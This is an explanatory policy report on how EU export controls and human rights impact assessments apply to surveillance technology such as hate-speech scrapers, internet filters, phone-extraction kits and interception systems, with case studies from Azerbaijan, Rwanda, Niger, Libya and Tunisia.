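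The harm must also be serious. Under the guidelines, this depends on the nature and consequences of the violation, so a single case can qualify if it affects a person severely enough. Arbitrary detention counts as internal repression. A fine of 30,000 roubles for insulting the president might be neither internal repression nor a serious violation, although a tool that led to thousands of such fines would be more likely to qualify.

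Finally, a cyber-surveillance item must be a dual-use item, and a vendor could argue that a hate speech classifier has no military use. That argument may soon become harder to make, because in September 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, recommended reading "dual-use" broadly, to take account of security and human rights concerns. The court does not have to follow her advice. Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens* reports that the case concerns an Austrian aircraft maker. Austria let the company export a two-seat aircraft and its technology to Myanmar's air force in 2019 but blocked a similar export in 2023.

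### Four products

The table applies the definition to four products. The answers are judgments about typical versions, and a national authority could decide otherwise.

| Product | Takes data from an information system? | Can people notice it? | Built mainly for covert surveillance? | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper that looks for hate speech in public posts | Yes | Usually not | Probably not | Probably not |
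| Wildlife drone | No, it films people directly | Sometimes | No | Not as a surveillance tool |
| National traffic filter | Yes | No | Depends on whether it tracks people | Probably, if it does |
| Phone-extraction kit | Yes | Usually, since police hold the phone | Probably not | Probably, if it breaks the lock |

The scraper fits none of the six listed kinds because it reads public pages and intercepts nothing. Under the catch-all, the vendor can say the scraper's main purpose is to find posts that break a rule. Companies use very similar software to track what people say about their brands, and the law treats purely commercial uses such as marketing as harmless. Russia's GRFC used one such service, Brand Analytics, to search for banned content.

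Whether a tool needs an export licence could depend on how the seller markets it. The guidelines give exporters a set of red flags, the first of which is marketing an item for covert surveillance. If a European firm sold the Qianyue assistant as its promoters described it, to find calls to demonstrate and send them to the authorities, it would struggle to deny that this was the tool's main purpose. The same firm could probably sell nearly identical code without a licence to an election commission as protection against incitement. If the commission later used it to search for insults to the president, the exporter would have broken no rule, because it knew of no such plan when it made the sale.

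Later updates might give the authorities another chance to require a licence. Sending software abroad electronically is an export, so each new version could in principle need one. An authority that had read about the commission's searches could tell the vendor that the next update needs a licence, if it accepted that the product met the definition.

The drone is the clearest case where the rule does not match the harm. The women at Corbett had no warning of the flights and could not avoid them. But the guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public places, because they film people directly and take nothing from an information system. Under the guidelines, using a drone for surveillance does not bring it under the definition either. Some drones need a licence under other entries on the list, but those entries concern the aircraft's capabilities.

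Under the guidelines, a camera system that uses artificial intelligence could be a cyber-surveillance item as a whole, and so could software that recognises faces in stored video. If the Corbett team's false claim about facial recognition had been true, the recognition software might have needed a licence, but only if its makers had designed it for covert surveillance and one of the three triggers applied. Software that counts animals and has a category for humans would probably still fall outside the rules.

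Whether the traffic filter is a listed item depends on what it records. The listed internet surveillance systems extract and index traffic on a national network, search it for personal details such as names or phone numbers, and map who is in contact with whom. A filter that only compares website names with a blocklist does none of this, and the definition does not mention censorship, such as blocking websites. Pakistan's present filter can show who visited which site, so a European company would probably need a licence to sell something like it. The law's preamble lists deep packet inspection among its main concerns, which would help an authority that wanted to use the catch-all. But it also excludes ordinary network security, which Pakistan's government now gives as the reason for its system.

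The parts of a filter are easier to export than the filter itself. Thales's licence-checking program does not monitor people, so it is very unlikely to meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. The guidelines encourage exporters to consider whether their product could become a component of a repressive system, but Article 5 does not let authorities require a licence for a component that is not itself a cyber-surveillance item.

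The EU's control list includes phone-extraction kits that break a device's lock. But under the guidelines, forensic tools are not cyber-surveillance items unless their makers specially designed them for covert surveillance. Sweden's export authority cited this passage when Human Rights Watch asked about MSAB, the Swedish rival of Cellebrite. Human Rights Watch concludes that the kits can escape control altogether, but the passage supports a narrower conclusion. A kit could still need a licence because it can defeat security, but its sale would not have to appear in the EU's figures on surveillance exports. Kits that were not designed for covert surveillance can also be used covertly. Jordanian activists knew that the police had their phones, but Slaviša Milanov in Serbia learned only later that someone had opened his.

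### Gifts, training, cloud access and banned AI

The law applies to gifts as well as sales. The exporter is normally whoever holds the contract with the foreign recipient, but if there is no contract, it is whoever has the power to send the item out of the Union. An aid agency in Berlin that donated an interception system would need a licence, just as a seller would. Money is not a dual-use item, so the law did not apply to the EU's financial contribution to the Tunisian project in which UNDP developed eMonitor+.

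Training is a larger gap. The Regulation controls "technical assistance", which includes instruction, repairs and advice, when it serves weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes, but not when it serves internal repression. A European consultant could probably teach a police unit to run a monitoring tool the unit already owned, as long as the lessons did not include handing over controlled software or technical information. The article on brokers has the same limit, so it could not be used on human rights grounds to stop a dealer in Paris from arranging the sale of an Israeli surveillance system to a third country.

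Offering software for download from outside the Union counts as an export. The position is less clear for a hosted tool, because a ministry that sends posts to a server in Frankfurt and gets back a list of flags never receives the program. An authority could argue that the vendor had made the software "available in an electronic form", in the words of the export definition, and the vendor could reply that it had supplied only results. The October 2024 guidelines do not address this question. If the vendor is right, a company that can read its customer's instructions, and so is best placed to notice repression, may have no duty under Article 5 to report it.

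A ban inside the EU does not automatically stop exports. Since February 2025 the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. It has also prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. These prohibitions apply to systems that companies sell, supply or use in the Union, so a firm that builds a system only for customers abroad appears to fall outside them.

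The dual-use law would then be the remaining check, and it would apply differently to the two banned products. A classroom emotion detector would probably need no licence, because pupils who know that a camera is reading their faces are not under covert surveillance. A tool that collects strangers' photographs to identify them comes much closer to the law's definition, but its exporter would need a licence only if the authority warned the company, the company made its own report, or a stricter national law required one. The guidelines do not list a prohibition under the AI Act as a red flag, although adding it would be easy.

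### What governments licensed in 2024

In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, compared with 330 authorisations and 20 denials in 2023, so the share of decisions that were denials fell from 5.7% to 4.2%.

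The refusal rate may be low because companies do not apply for sales they expect the authority to reject, and because many applications concern harmless buyers, so it does not by itself show that officials are careless. The rate would be much more informative if the figures included what the 13 rejected buyers wanted to buy and how they differed from the 293 successful ones.

Phone and radio interception systems accounted for 233 applications, software for analysing intercepted communications for 46, and tools for spyware for 18. If each application counts once, only 23 remain for everything else, including national internet surveillance, forensic tools and all the unlisted items under the catch-all. Groups of experts from the member states and the Commission decide case by case whether an unlisted item meets the definition. The catch-all may have discouraged some sales before anyone applied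 for a licence, but it has led to few applications for scrapers or camera systems.

Member states reported the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls on all dual-use goods, from nuclear equipment to chemicals. They also counted 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties or fines. The report does not give a separate number for surveillance technology.

### Azerbaijan and Rwanda

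The Commission publishes the types of surveillance technology and the destinations in separate lists, so its reports don't show which country applied to buy which technology. To find out, Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states. Seven countries sent data. Eight national or regional authorities said they had reported no such exports to the Commission in the previous five years. The other 12 requests were refused or, in France's case, not answered. Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused.

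Governments that refused to release figures gave reasons that included trade secrets, security and relations with other countries, although the spreadsheets Human Rights Watch did receive contain no company names or technical details. The Netherlands refused even though its ministry had already published a version of the figures. The Netherlands and Slovenia had asked the Commission how to answer, and their replies repeated its suggested wording almost exactly.

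For 2023, Poland reported applications for only one type of surveillance technology, interception systems, and no denials. It must therefore have approved interception systems for every destination on its list, including Rwanda. Bulgaria, which reported authorisations rather than applications, licensed spyware-related tools, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022. Between 2020 and 2023 it also licensed surveillance exports to some 20 other countries, including Jordan and Serbia.

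Export authorities could have looked up both buyers' records of surveillance abuse. Before 2022, researchers had documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of spyware and interception against journalists and civil society. Rwanda had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Bulgaria's economy ministry said that it did not allow exports that contradicted its human rights commitments and had "zero tolerance for abuses", but it would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk of misuse in Rwanda and found none.

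Poland's answer is hard to accept without more detail. The end user may have had no part in repression, or the licence may have carried strict conditions, but the ministry could have said so without naming the exporter. The study does not show that anyone used the Polish or Bulgarian products against a critic, and it does not identify the products or the companies. Circles, a surveillance firm linked to the maker of Pegasus, holds a Bulgarian export licence, but nothing in the data connects it to Azerbaijan. The documented failing is serious in itself. Governments approved sales to buyers with bad records and cannot or will not explain why.

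Sweden reported even less. It gave the Commission one of the four spreadsheets that the reporting guidelines call for and cited secrecy for the omissions. According to trade data, MSAB exported extraction tools to India every year from 2023, but none of those sales appears in the Swedish figures on surveillance items.

The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". It said it had listed products and destinations separately because only a few companies sold such items, and combining the lists might identify them. This is a reasonable concern for a country with one exporter. But the Regulation calls for figures on applications by item, issuing country and destination, and the legislators who wrote it expected outsiders to use them. Publishing the combined figures after two years would protect most negotiations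 and still let researchers check old decisions. The report on 2024 came out in June 2026, so this would add only about six months of delay.

### The evaluation

The Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law and report its findings between September 2026 and September 2028, and to evaluate Article 5 after September 2024. The Commission is now doing both evaluations together, so its findings are due by September 2028. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026 and covered the surveillance controls. Any change to the Regulation would need a new proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states.

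Priorities for the rules differ so far. The European Commission said changes might be needed to meet new security threats while reducing the burden on business, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Human Rights Watch wants each member state to publish the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every application, and companies to publish their risk assessments. It also wants the guidelines to match the Union's corporate due diligence directive. Governments competing for chip technology may give these demands less attention. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chipmaking equipment and advanced computing parts among the September 2026 additions to the control list.

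More transparency would help with interception systems but would do little about the scraper, since exporting it doesn't require a licence. For such tools, it would be more useful to change the definition and the triggers. The Commission could clarify in its guidelines that a product counts as surveillance technology if its features allow covert tracking of people and the buyer is a police or intelligence service, however the product is marketed. Exporters would resist, with some reason, because the rule would also cover ordinary search software sold to a fraud squad. A narrower version could apply only to countries where courts do not review surveillance.

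### American controls on human rights grounds

The United States requires a licence to export police equipment such as lie detectors and fingerprint systems to most countries. Since 2020, officials have also weighed human rights when reviewing licence applications for almost any other controlled item. The Commerce Department can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, as it did with Sandvine in 2024. The list can cover suppliers as well as users, while the EU's Article 5 applies to one export at a time.

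In July 2024 the department proposed two additions. The first would have put facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning on the control list, but not those that unlock a phone or an office door. The second would have required a licence to send any item on the list to "foreign-security end users" in certain countries, meaning police and other bodies with powers such as arrest, search or monitoring. Neither had become a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and they have no legal force until the department adopts them.

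The proposal on security users avoids the hardest part of the European test, because officials would need to establish only who was buying a product, not what its designers intended. If a government bought a tool to find traffickers and later used it against critics, the licence requirement would already have applied. But the proposal would have covered only about two dozen countries, mostly those under American arms embargoes, and Jordan, Pakistan and Tunisia were not among them. A program that scrapes public posts may well not be on any control list.

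## Human rights impact assessments before a transfer

A human rights impact assessment starts with the people a project could harm rather than how a tool is designed, so it can cover even a scraper that needs no export licence. The best-known method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles address companies and are not legally binding, but an aid agency can follow the same steps.

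### How an assessment works

The supplier first works out whom the product could harm. It asks those people about the risks or, if contact would endanger them, asks others who know their situation. It then rates the severity of each possible harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it would affect) and its remediability (how far anyone could restore the victims to their earlier position). It estimates likelihood separately. A supplier that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, so a modest risk of torture comes before a near-certain inconvenience.

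Next, the supplier chooses measures against each harm, later checks whether they worked, and publishes enough for outsiders to judge them. It may leave out details that would endanger someone. If it can't prevent a severe harm and has no prospect of gaining the influence to do so, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm leaving would cause.

Suppose that a development agency offers an election commission software that collects public posts, flags hate speech and false claims, and saves each author's name with a screenshot. The president appoints the commission's members, and false statements about officials carry up to five years in prison. The agency's ratings might look like this:

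| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission has lawful posts removed because of wrong flags | Low | Thousands | Mostly, if the posts return before polling day | Very high |
| Voters stop discussing the election online | Moderate | Perhaps millions | Not after the vote | Moderate |
| Prosecutors use the screenshots against critics | Very high | Perhaps dozens | No | Depends on the commission's record |

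The agency should deal with the prosecutions first. They would affect far fewer people than the harms to voters or the wrong flags, but nobody can give back years spent in prison.

To judge how likely abuse is, the assessor needs to know who really picks the election commissioners, whether the president can dismiss them, whether they have filed complaints against journalists and whether they obey the courts. Formal appointment by the head of state is not enough evidence, because some democracies do the same. In Tunisia in early 2023, an assessor would have found that the election commission had filed 24 complaints against media outlets and Facebook pages the previous December.

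If the commission agreed to let the agency run the software and to receive only weekly totals, the tool would add little to officials' power to find critics, and the project could reasonably go ahead.

The agency should stop the transfer if the commission insists on receiving names, the law allows prison sentences for criticism that international law protects, and no court or regulator has shown that it can restrain the commission. Any one of these conditions might be manageable, but together they make severe and irreversible harm likely and leave nobody in the country able to prevent it. The agency should write this rule down before talks begin, because cancelling gets harder once a minister has announced the project. If the agency stops, incitement may go unnoticed. It could reduce that risk by offering the software to journalists and election observers, as UNDP did in Peru.

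### EU surveillance aid in Africa

In 2015 the EU created an Emergency Trust Fund for Africa to address the causes of irregular migration. It paid for projects in 26 countries, including biometric identity databases and equipment for border forces. In October 2021 Privacy International and five other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the European Commission, which managed the fund, should have assessed the human rights risks before helping governments to build surveillance capacity.

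The organisations' main example was Niger. Its authorities had received surveillance drones, cameras and software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies mobile phones nearby. The organisations said this happened during a crackdown on activists, in a country whose law lacked essential safeguards. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, from November 2022, records no case in which Niger used this equipment against a particular activist. The inquiry covered what the Commission knew when it approved the projects, not what happened afterwards.

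The Commission answered that no rule obliged it to carry out human rights impact assessments, and that it took human rights into account throughout. Its experts reviewed each project's "action document", which sets out the aims and risks, and a committee of donor governments then voted on it. The Commission could suspend funding if a partner government violated human rights, but it considered the partner government mainly responsible for respecting them. It had also told one of the organisations that it could not require a partner country to adopt EU-standard data protection law before receiving a civil registry.

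The point about civil registries has some merit. People need identity papers to open a bank account or enrol a child in school, and a poor country may take years to pass and enforce a privacy law. But the Commission could have set conditions for the project itself, for example by keeping the police out of the database. The Commission's argument about responsibility is weaker. Ferstman (2020) argues in *Human Rights Due Diligence Policies Applied to Extraterritorial Cooperation* that states and organisations that provide equipment or training have their own duty to take all reasonable steps to prevent violations, even when someone else commits them.

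Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, found that the Commission's safeguards were not sufficient. Her team examined 20 projects and found only three action documents that clearly identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed measures against it. The sections on risk mostly dealt with logistics. Internal guidance told the Commission's experts that one session should be enough to review a project, and the committee could have as little as five working days to read the document. The team found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

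O'Reilly also rejected the Commission's reliance on suspending funds. Suspension comes after the harm, and it seemed possible only for some projects, not those that transferred technology or skills. A government that already has a wiretapping centre can keep using it after the payments stop. The Commission had also said that the fund had no mandate to monitor how countries used the tools after a project ended. The Commission could therefore have reliably prevented misuse only before delivery.

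O'Reilly suggested that the guidelines for future trust fund projects require a human rights impact assessment, with mitigation measures, in a separate document or a distinct section of the action document. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and this one did not ask it to reassess equipment it had already paid for. Privacy International's *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights* described the outcome as a finding that the Commission had failed to take the measures needed to protect human rights in these transfers. That goes a little further than the decision, which left open whether the transfers should have taken place.

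### What had changed by 2026

The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU spends its money, found much the same problem in a follow-up audit of the fund. The Commission could produce notes of the experts' review for only eight of the 16 projects sampled. Five action documents involved especially high risks, such as security work in volatile areas, and two of these mentioned no risk to human rights.

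Unlike the Ombudsman, the auditors also checked whether anyone had carried out the promised measures. Under the plan for a border project in Libya, Italian police would monitor the use of the equipment and Libyan officials would be vetted against strict criteria. The auditors found too little evidence that either had happened since the project began in 2018. During the project, the Commission added a clause to one contract that made deliveries conditional on respect for human rights, but the clause did not cover equipment already delivered.

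Outside consultants had been more positive, finding 121 of 130 projects free of human rights issues. But the auditors read 58 reports that staff had written on their own field visits, and only one showed that anyone had checked whether the project was doing harm. Ten programme officers told the auditors that they had reported allegations of human rights violations to colleagues, but headquarters had a record of one.

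The Commission told the auditors which kinds of situation would make it suspend activities in Libya. The auditors found clear signs that one of these had occurred, but the Commission had suspended nothing. It argued that support had to continue to save lives and relieve migrants' suffering. This is a serious reason and may have justified continuing some of the aid, such as medical care, but it is less convincing for patrol boats and vehicles, which the Commission could have considered separately.

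The auditors asked that, by the end of 2025, the Commission systematically assess human rights risks when designing projects and record its reasons for continuing or suspending aid. No published follow-up shows whether it has done so. A follow-up may take a while, since the auditors published their check on their 2018 recommendations six years later.

In July 2023 the European Commission signed a memorandum with Tunisian President Saied's government that promised money for border control, among other things. It had carried out no separate human rights impact assessment and argued that a non-binding political agreement did not need one. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission intends to guarantee respect*, from October 2024, reports that the Commission had completed a risk exercise covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law before it signed. The Commission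 had not mentioned this when the Ombudsman first asked. The memorandum had no monitoring mechanism and no provision for ending the funding if violations occurred.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed* (2023) accepted reviews by Frontex's rights officer as an adequate substitute for an impact assessment. But Frontex kept the procedure confidential, and the reviews discussed the agency's own legal liability and reputation. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, said that an assessment should look first at the risk to people, and recommended that Frontex always assess surveillance transfers to countries with poor human rights records.

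The clearest new rule covers security support. EU foreign ministers approved a due diligence policy in February 2024, according to *EU adopts due diligence policy to anchor human rights systematically*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Under the text the EEAS had circulated four months earlier, *European Union's human rights and international humanitarian law due diligence policy* (2023), officials should assess the country, the particular force that will receive the support, and what could go wrong if the EU gave none, then rate the risk as low, medium or high. Following UN practice, a high rating means that safeguards may not be enough and officials should reconsider the support. Planning for EU missions must now include a human rights risk analysis, and a handbook on the policy came out in 2025, according to CEP's *EU Human Rights and Due Diligence Policy (HRDDP) Training*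 (2026).

The policy would probably not have covered the trust fund, however, because the fund was a form of development aid and the policy applies to the EU's foreign and defence policy instruments, such as police training missions. Its list of serious violations includes killings, torture and unlawful imprisonment but not unlawful surveillance, although officials should also consider other violations that are systematic, widespread or of similar gravity. An official could therefore rate a wiretapping centre as low-risk unless the assessment considered how an intercepted call was likely to lead to an arrest.

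### Google, Microsoft and a UN programme

Before releasing a service that recognises celebrities in video, Google hired BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to assess it. Google published BSR's summary in 2019, but not the full assessment. It then offered the service only to approved media and entertainment companies, with a fixed list of celebrities who could ask to be removed. These limits address repurposing, because a police force could not become a customer or add a protester's face. Google could enforce them because the service ran on its own servers.

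In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund bought a minority stake in AnyVision, an Israeli maker of facial recognition software. After NBC News reported that the software was behind a secret surveillance programme in the West Bank, Microsoft hired a team led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to audit the company. In March 2020 the two companies published a short statement of the results, but not the audit itself. The audit confirmed that Israel used the software at border checkpoints but did not support the claim of mass surveillance. Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, because a small shareholder has too little control over how customers use it.

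Both companies chose and paid their assessors, and both accepted limits on their business afterwards, which is some evidence that a paid assessment can affect a decision. But companies have little reason to publicise assessments that changed nothing, so these cases may be better than most. Microsoft's decision did not depend on proof of abuse, and a supplier that waits for proof may wait for years.

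AI for Safer Children uses a different kind of check, vetting police officers before admitting them to an online hub where they can learn about AI tools for investigating child abuse and find suppliers. The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) started the programme in 2020 with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, which has supported it since. UNICRI publishes general ethical principles for the programme, but apparently not the results of its vetting, such as which agencies it has turned away. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a force's treatment of journalists counts against it.

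Vetting officers is also different from assessing a tool in a particular country. Software that only matches known abuse images is hard to use against critics, but a face-matching tool that can identify a missing child can also identify a demonstrator. UNICRI could ask for a fuller assessment of tools that can search for anyone.

The Emirati government helped to found the children's programme, which decides which police forces to trust. Researchers found in 2012 that the country had used two European spyware products against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence, according to Human Rights Watch. No public evidence connects the programme with the surveillance of critics, but given this record, it would help to know what part, if any, the ministry plays in the vetting.

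### What companies must now do

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights harms linked to their business and to act on them. Legislators adopted it in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that turnover in the EU. These companies have until July 2029 to comply. Thales is large enough to be covered, but Utimaco and MSAB, which sell interception and phone-extraction products, are far too small.

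The directive also does not cover how customers use a product. Companies must examine their own operations, their subsidiaries, their suppliers, and the businesses that distribute, transport or store products for them, but not what a police force does with software after buying it. For dual-use items, coverage ends even earlier, at the export-licensing process, as Human Rights Watch points out. Even Thales would therefore not have to examine how Pakistan uses a filter that contains its licensing software. The directive might still lead a company to ask more questions before a sale.

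The Commission proposed these cuts without a new impact assessment of the law itself. It cited urgency and said that its staff paper built on the assessment for the original directive. ClientEarth disputes these arguments in *Comments on the Commission's reply* (2025). The European Ombudsman (2025) issued a recommendation in November 2025 covering this and two other urgent proposals. The Commission replied in February 2026, and the Ombudsman called the reply constructive on its *What's new* page.

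The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, updated its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 2023. Under them, companies should carry out due diligence on the sale and use of their technology, including harms that customers cause. The OECD added due diligence guidance for AI in 2026. Both documents are voluntary for companies, but each participating government must have a contact point that hears complaints.

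The British contact point for the OECD Guidelines handled a complaint about Gamma International after researchers linked the company's FinFisher spyware to Bahrain. It concluded in 2015 that Gamma's human rights due diligence fell short of the Guidelines, but it could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. It had no power to fine the company or order it to pay compensation, so a victim seeking compensation would still need to go to court.

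### Do assessments legitimise decided sales?

Some critics object that assessments mainly serve to make a sale that has already been decided look responsible. The Commission's record gives them good evidence. One trust fund action document listed a human rights impact assessment as necessary but scheduled it for after the project's approval. The safeguards for the Libyan border project looked strict on paper, but the auditors found little sign of them in practice. According to the EU's security support policy, safeguards "may widen the area of possible support", so an assessment can also make possible a transfer that would otherwise look too risky.

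Officials can cite an unpublished assessment without outsiders being able to check it. In April 2022 a European Commission official told a committee of the European Parliament that the contractor monitoring projects in Libya had reported no violations directly related to the fund's spending. A journalist asked for documents to check this, and the Commission refused to release most of them. The European Ombudsman, O'Reilly, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of the request, according to her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give wider public access*. She accepted that some papers had to stay secret to protect the contractor's staff in Libya, but suggested that the Commission at least give the journalist evidence for the statement, if necessary in a new document without confidential details. Another request, for papers on a biometric identity project under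 the same fund, went unanswered for 17 months, according to Brussels Signal's *EU Ombudsman slams EC for maladministration* (2025).

The best reply to the critics is that without an assessment, the sale would usually go ahead anyway and nobody would have to write down the risks. A published assessment records what the supplier knew. If an agency rates prosecutions as likely and delivers the software anyway, a journalist, a parliament or a lawyer for an imprisoned critic can use the assessment to hold it accountable, and the agency can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Google's case also shows that an assessment can change a product before anyone sells it.

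An assessment works only if it comes before the contract, names in advance the findings that would stop the project, and is public. In 2022, O'Reilly suggested that the Commission present measures against the risks, but not that it state when no measure would be enough. The EU's security policy comes closer to setting such a limit, because a high risk rating should lead officials to reconsider. But those officials make the rating themselves, and they may want the project to succeed. Someone outside the team that negotiates the deal should have the power to stop it, and the supplier should publish how often that person does. An assessor who approves every transfer may have good reasons, but would have to explain them.

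In *External Migration Policies Under the Human Rights Lens* (2026), Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, gives governments a checklist of six areas to consider before they cooperate with other countries on migration. To guard against misuse, he adds that following the steps does not guarantee compliance with human rights and that the document is not an endorsement of any particular project. A supplier could put the same warning on its assessments, though a ministry that wanted a favourable headline would probably leave it out.
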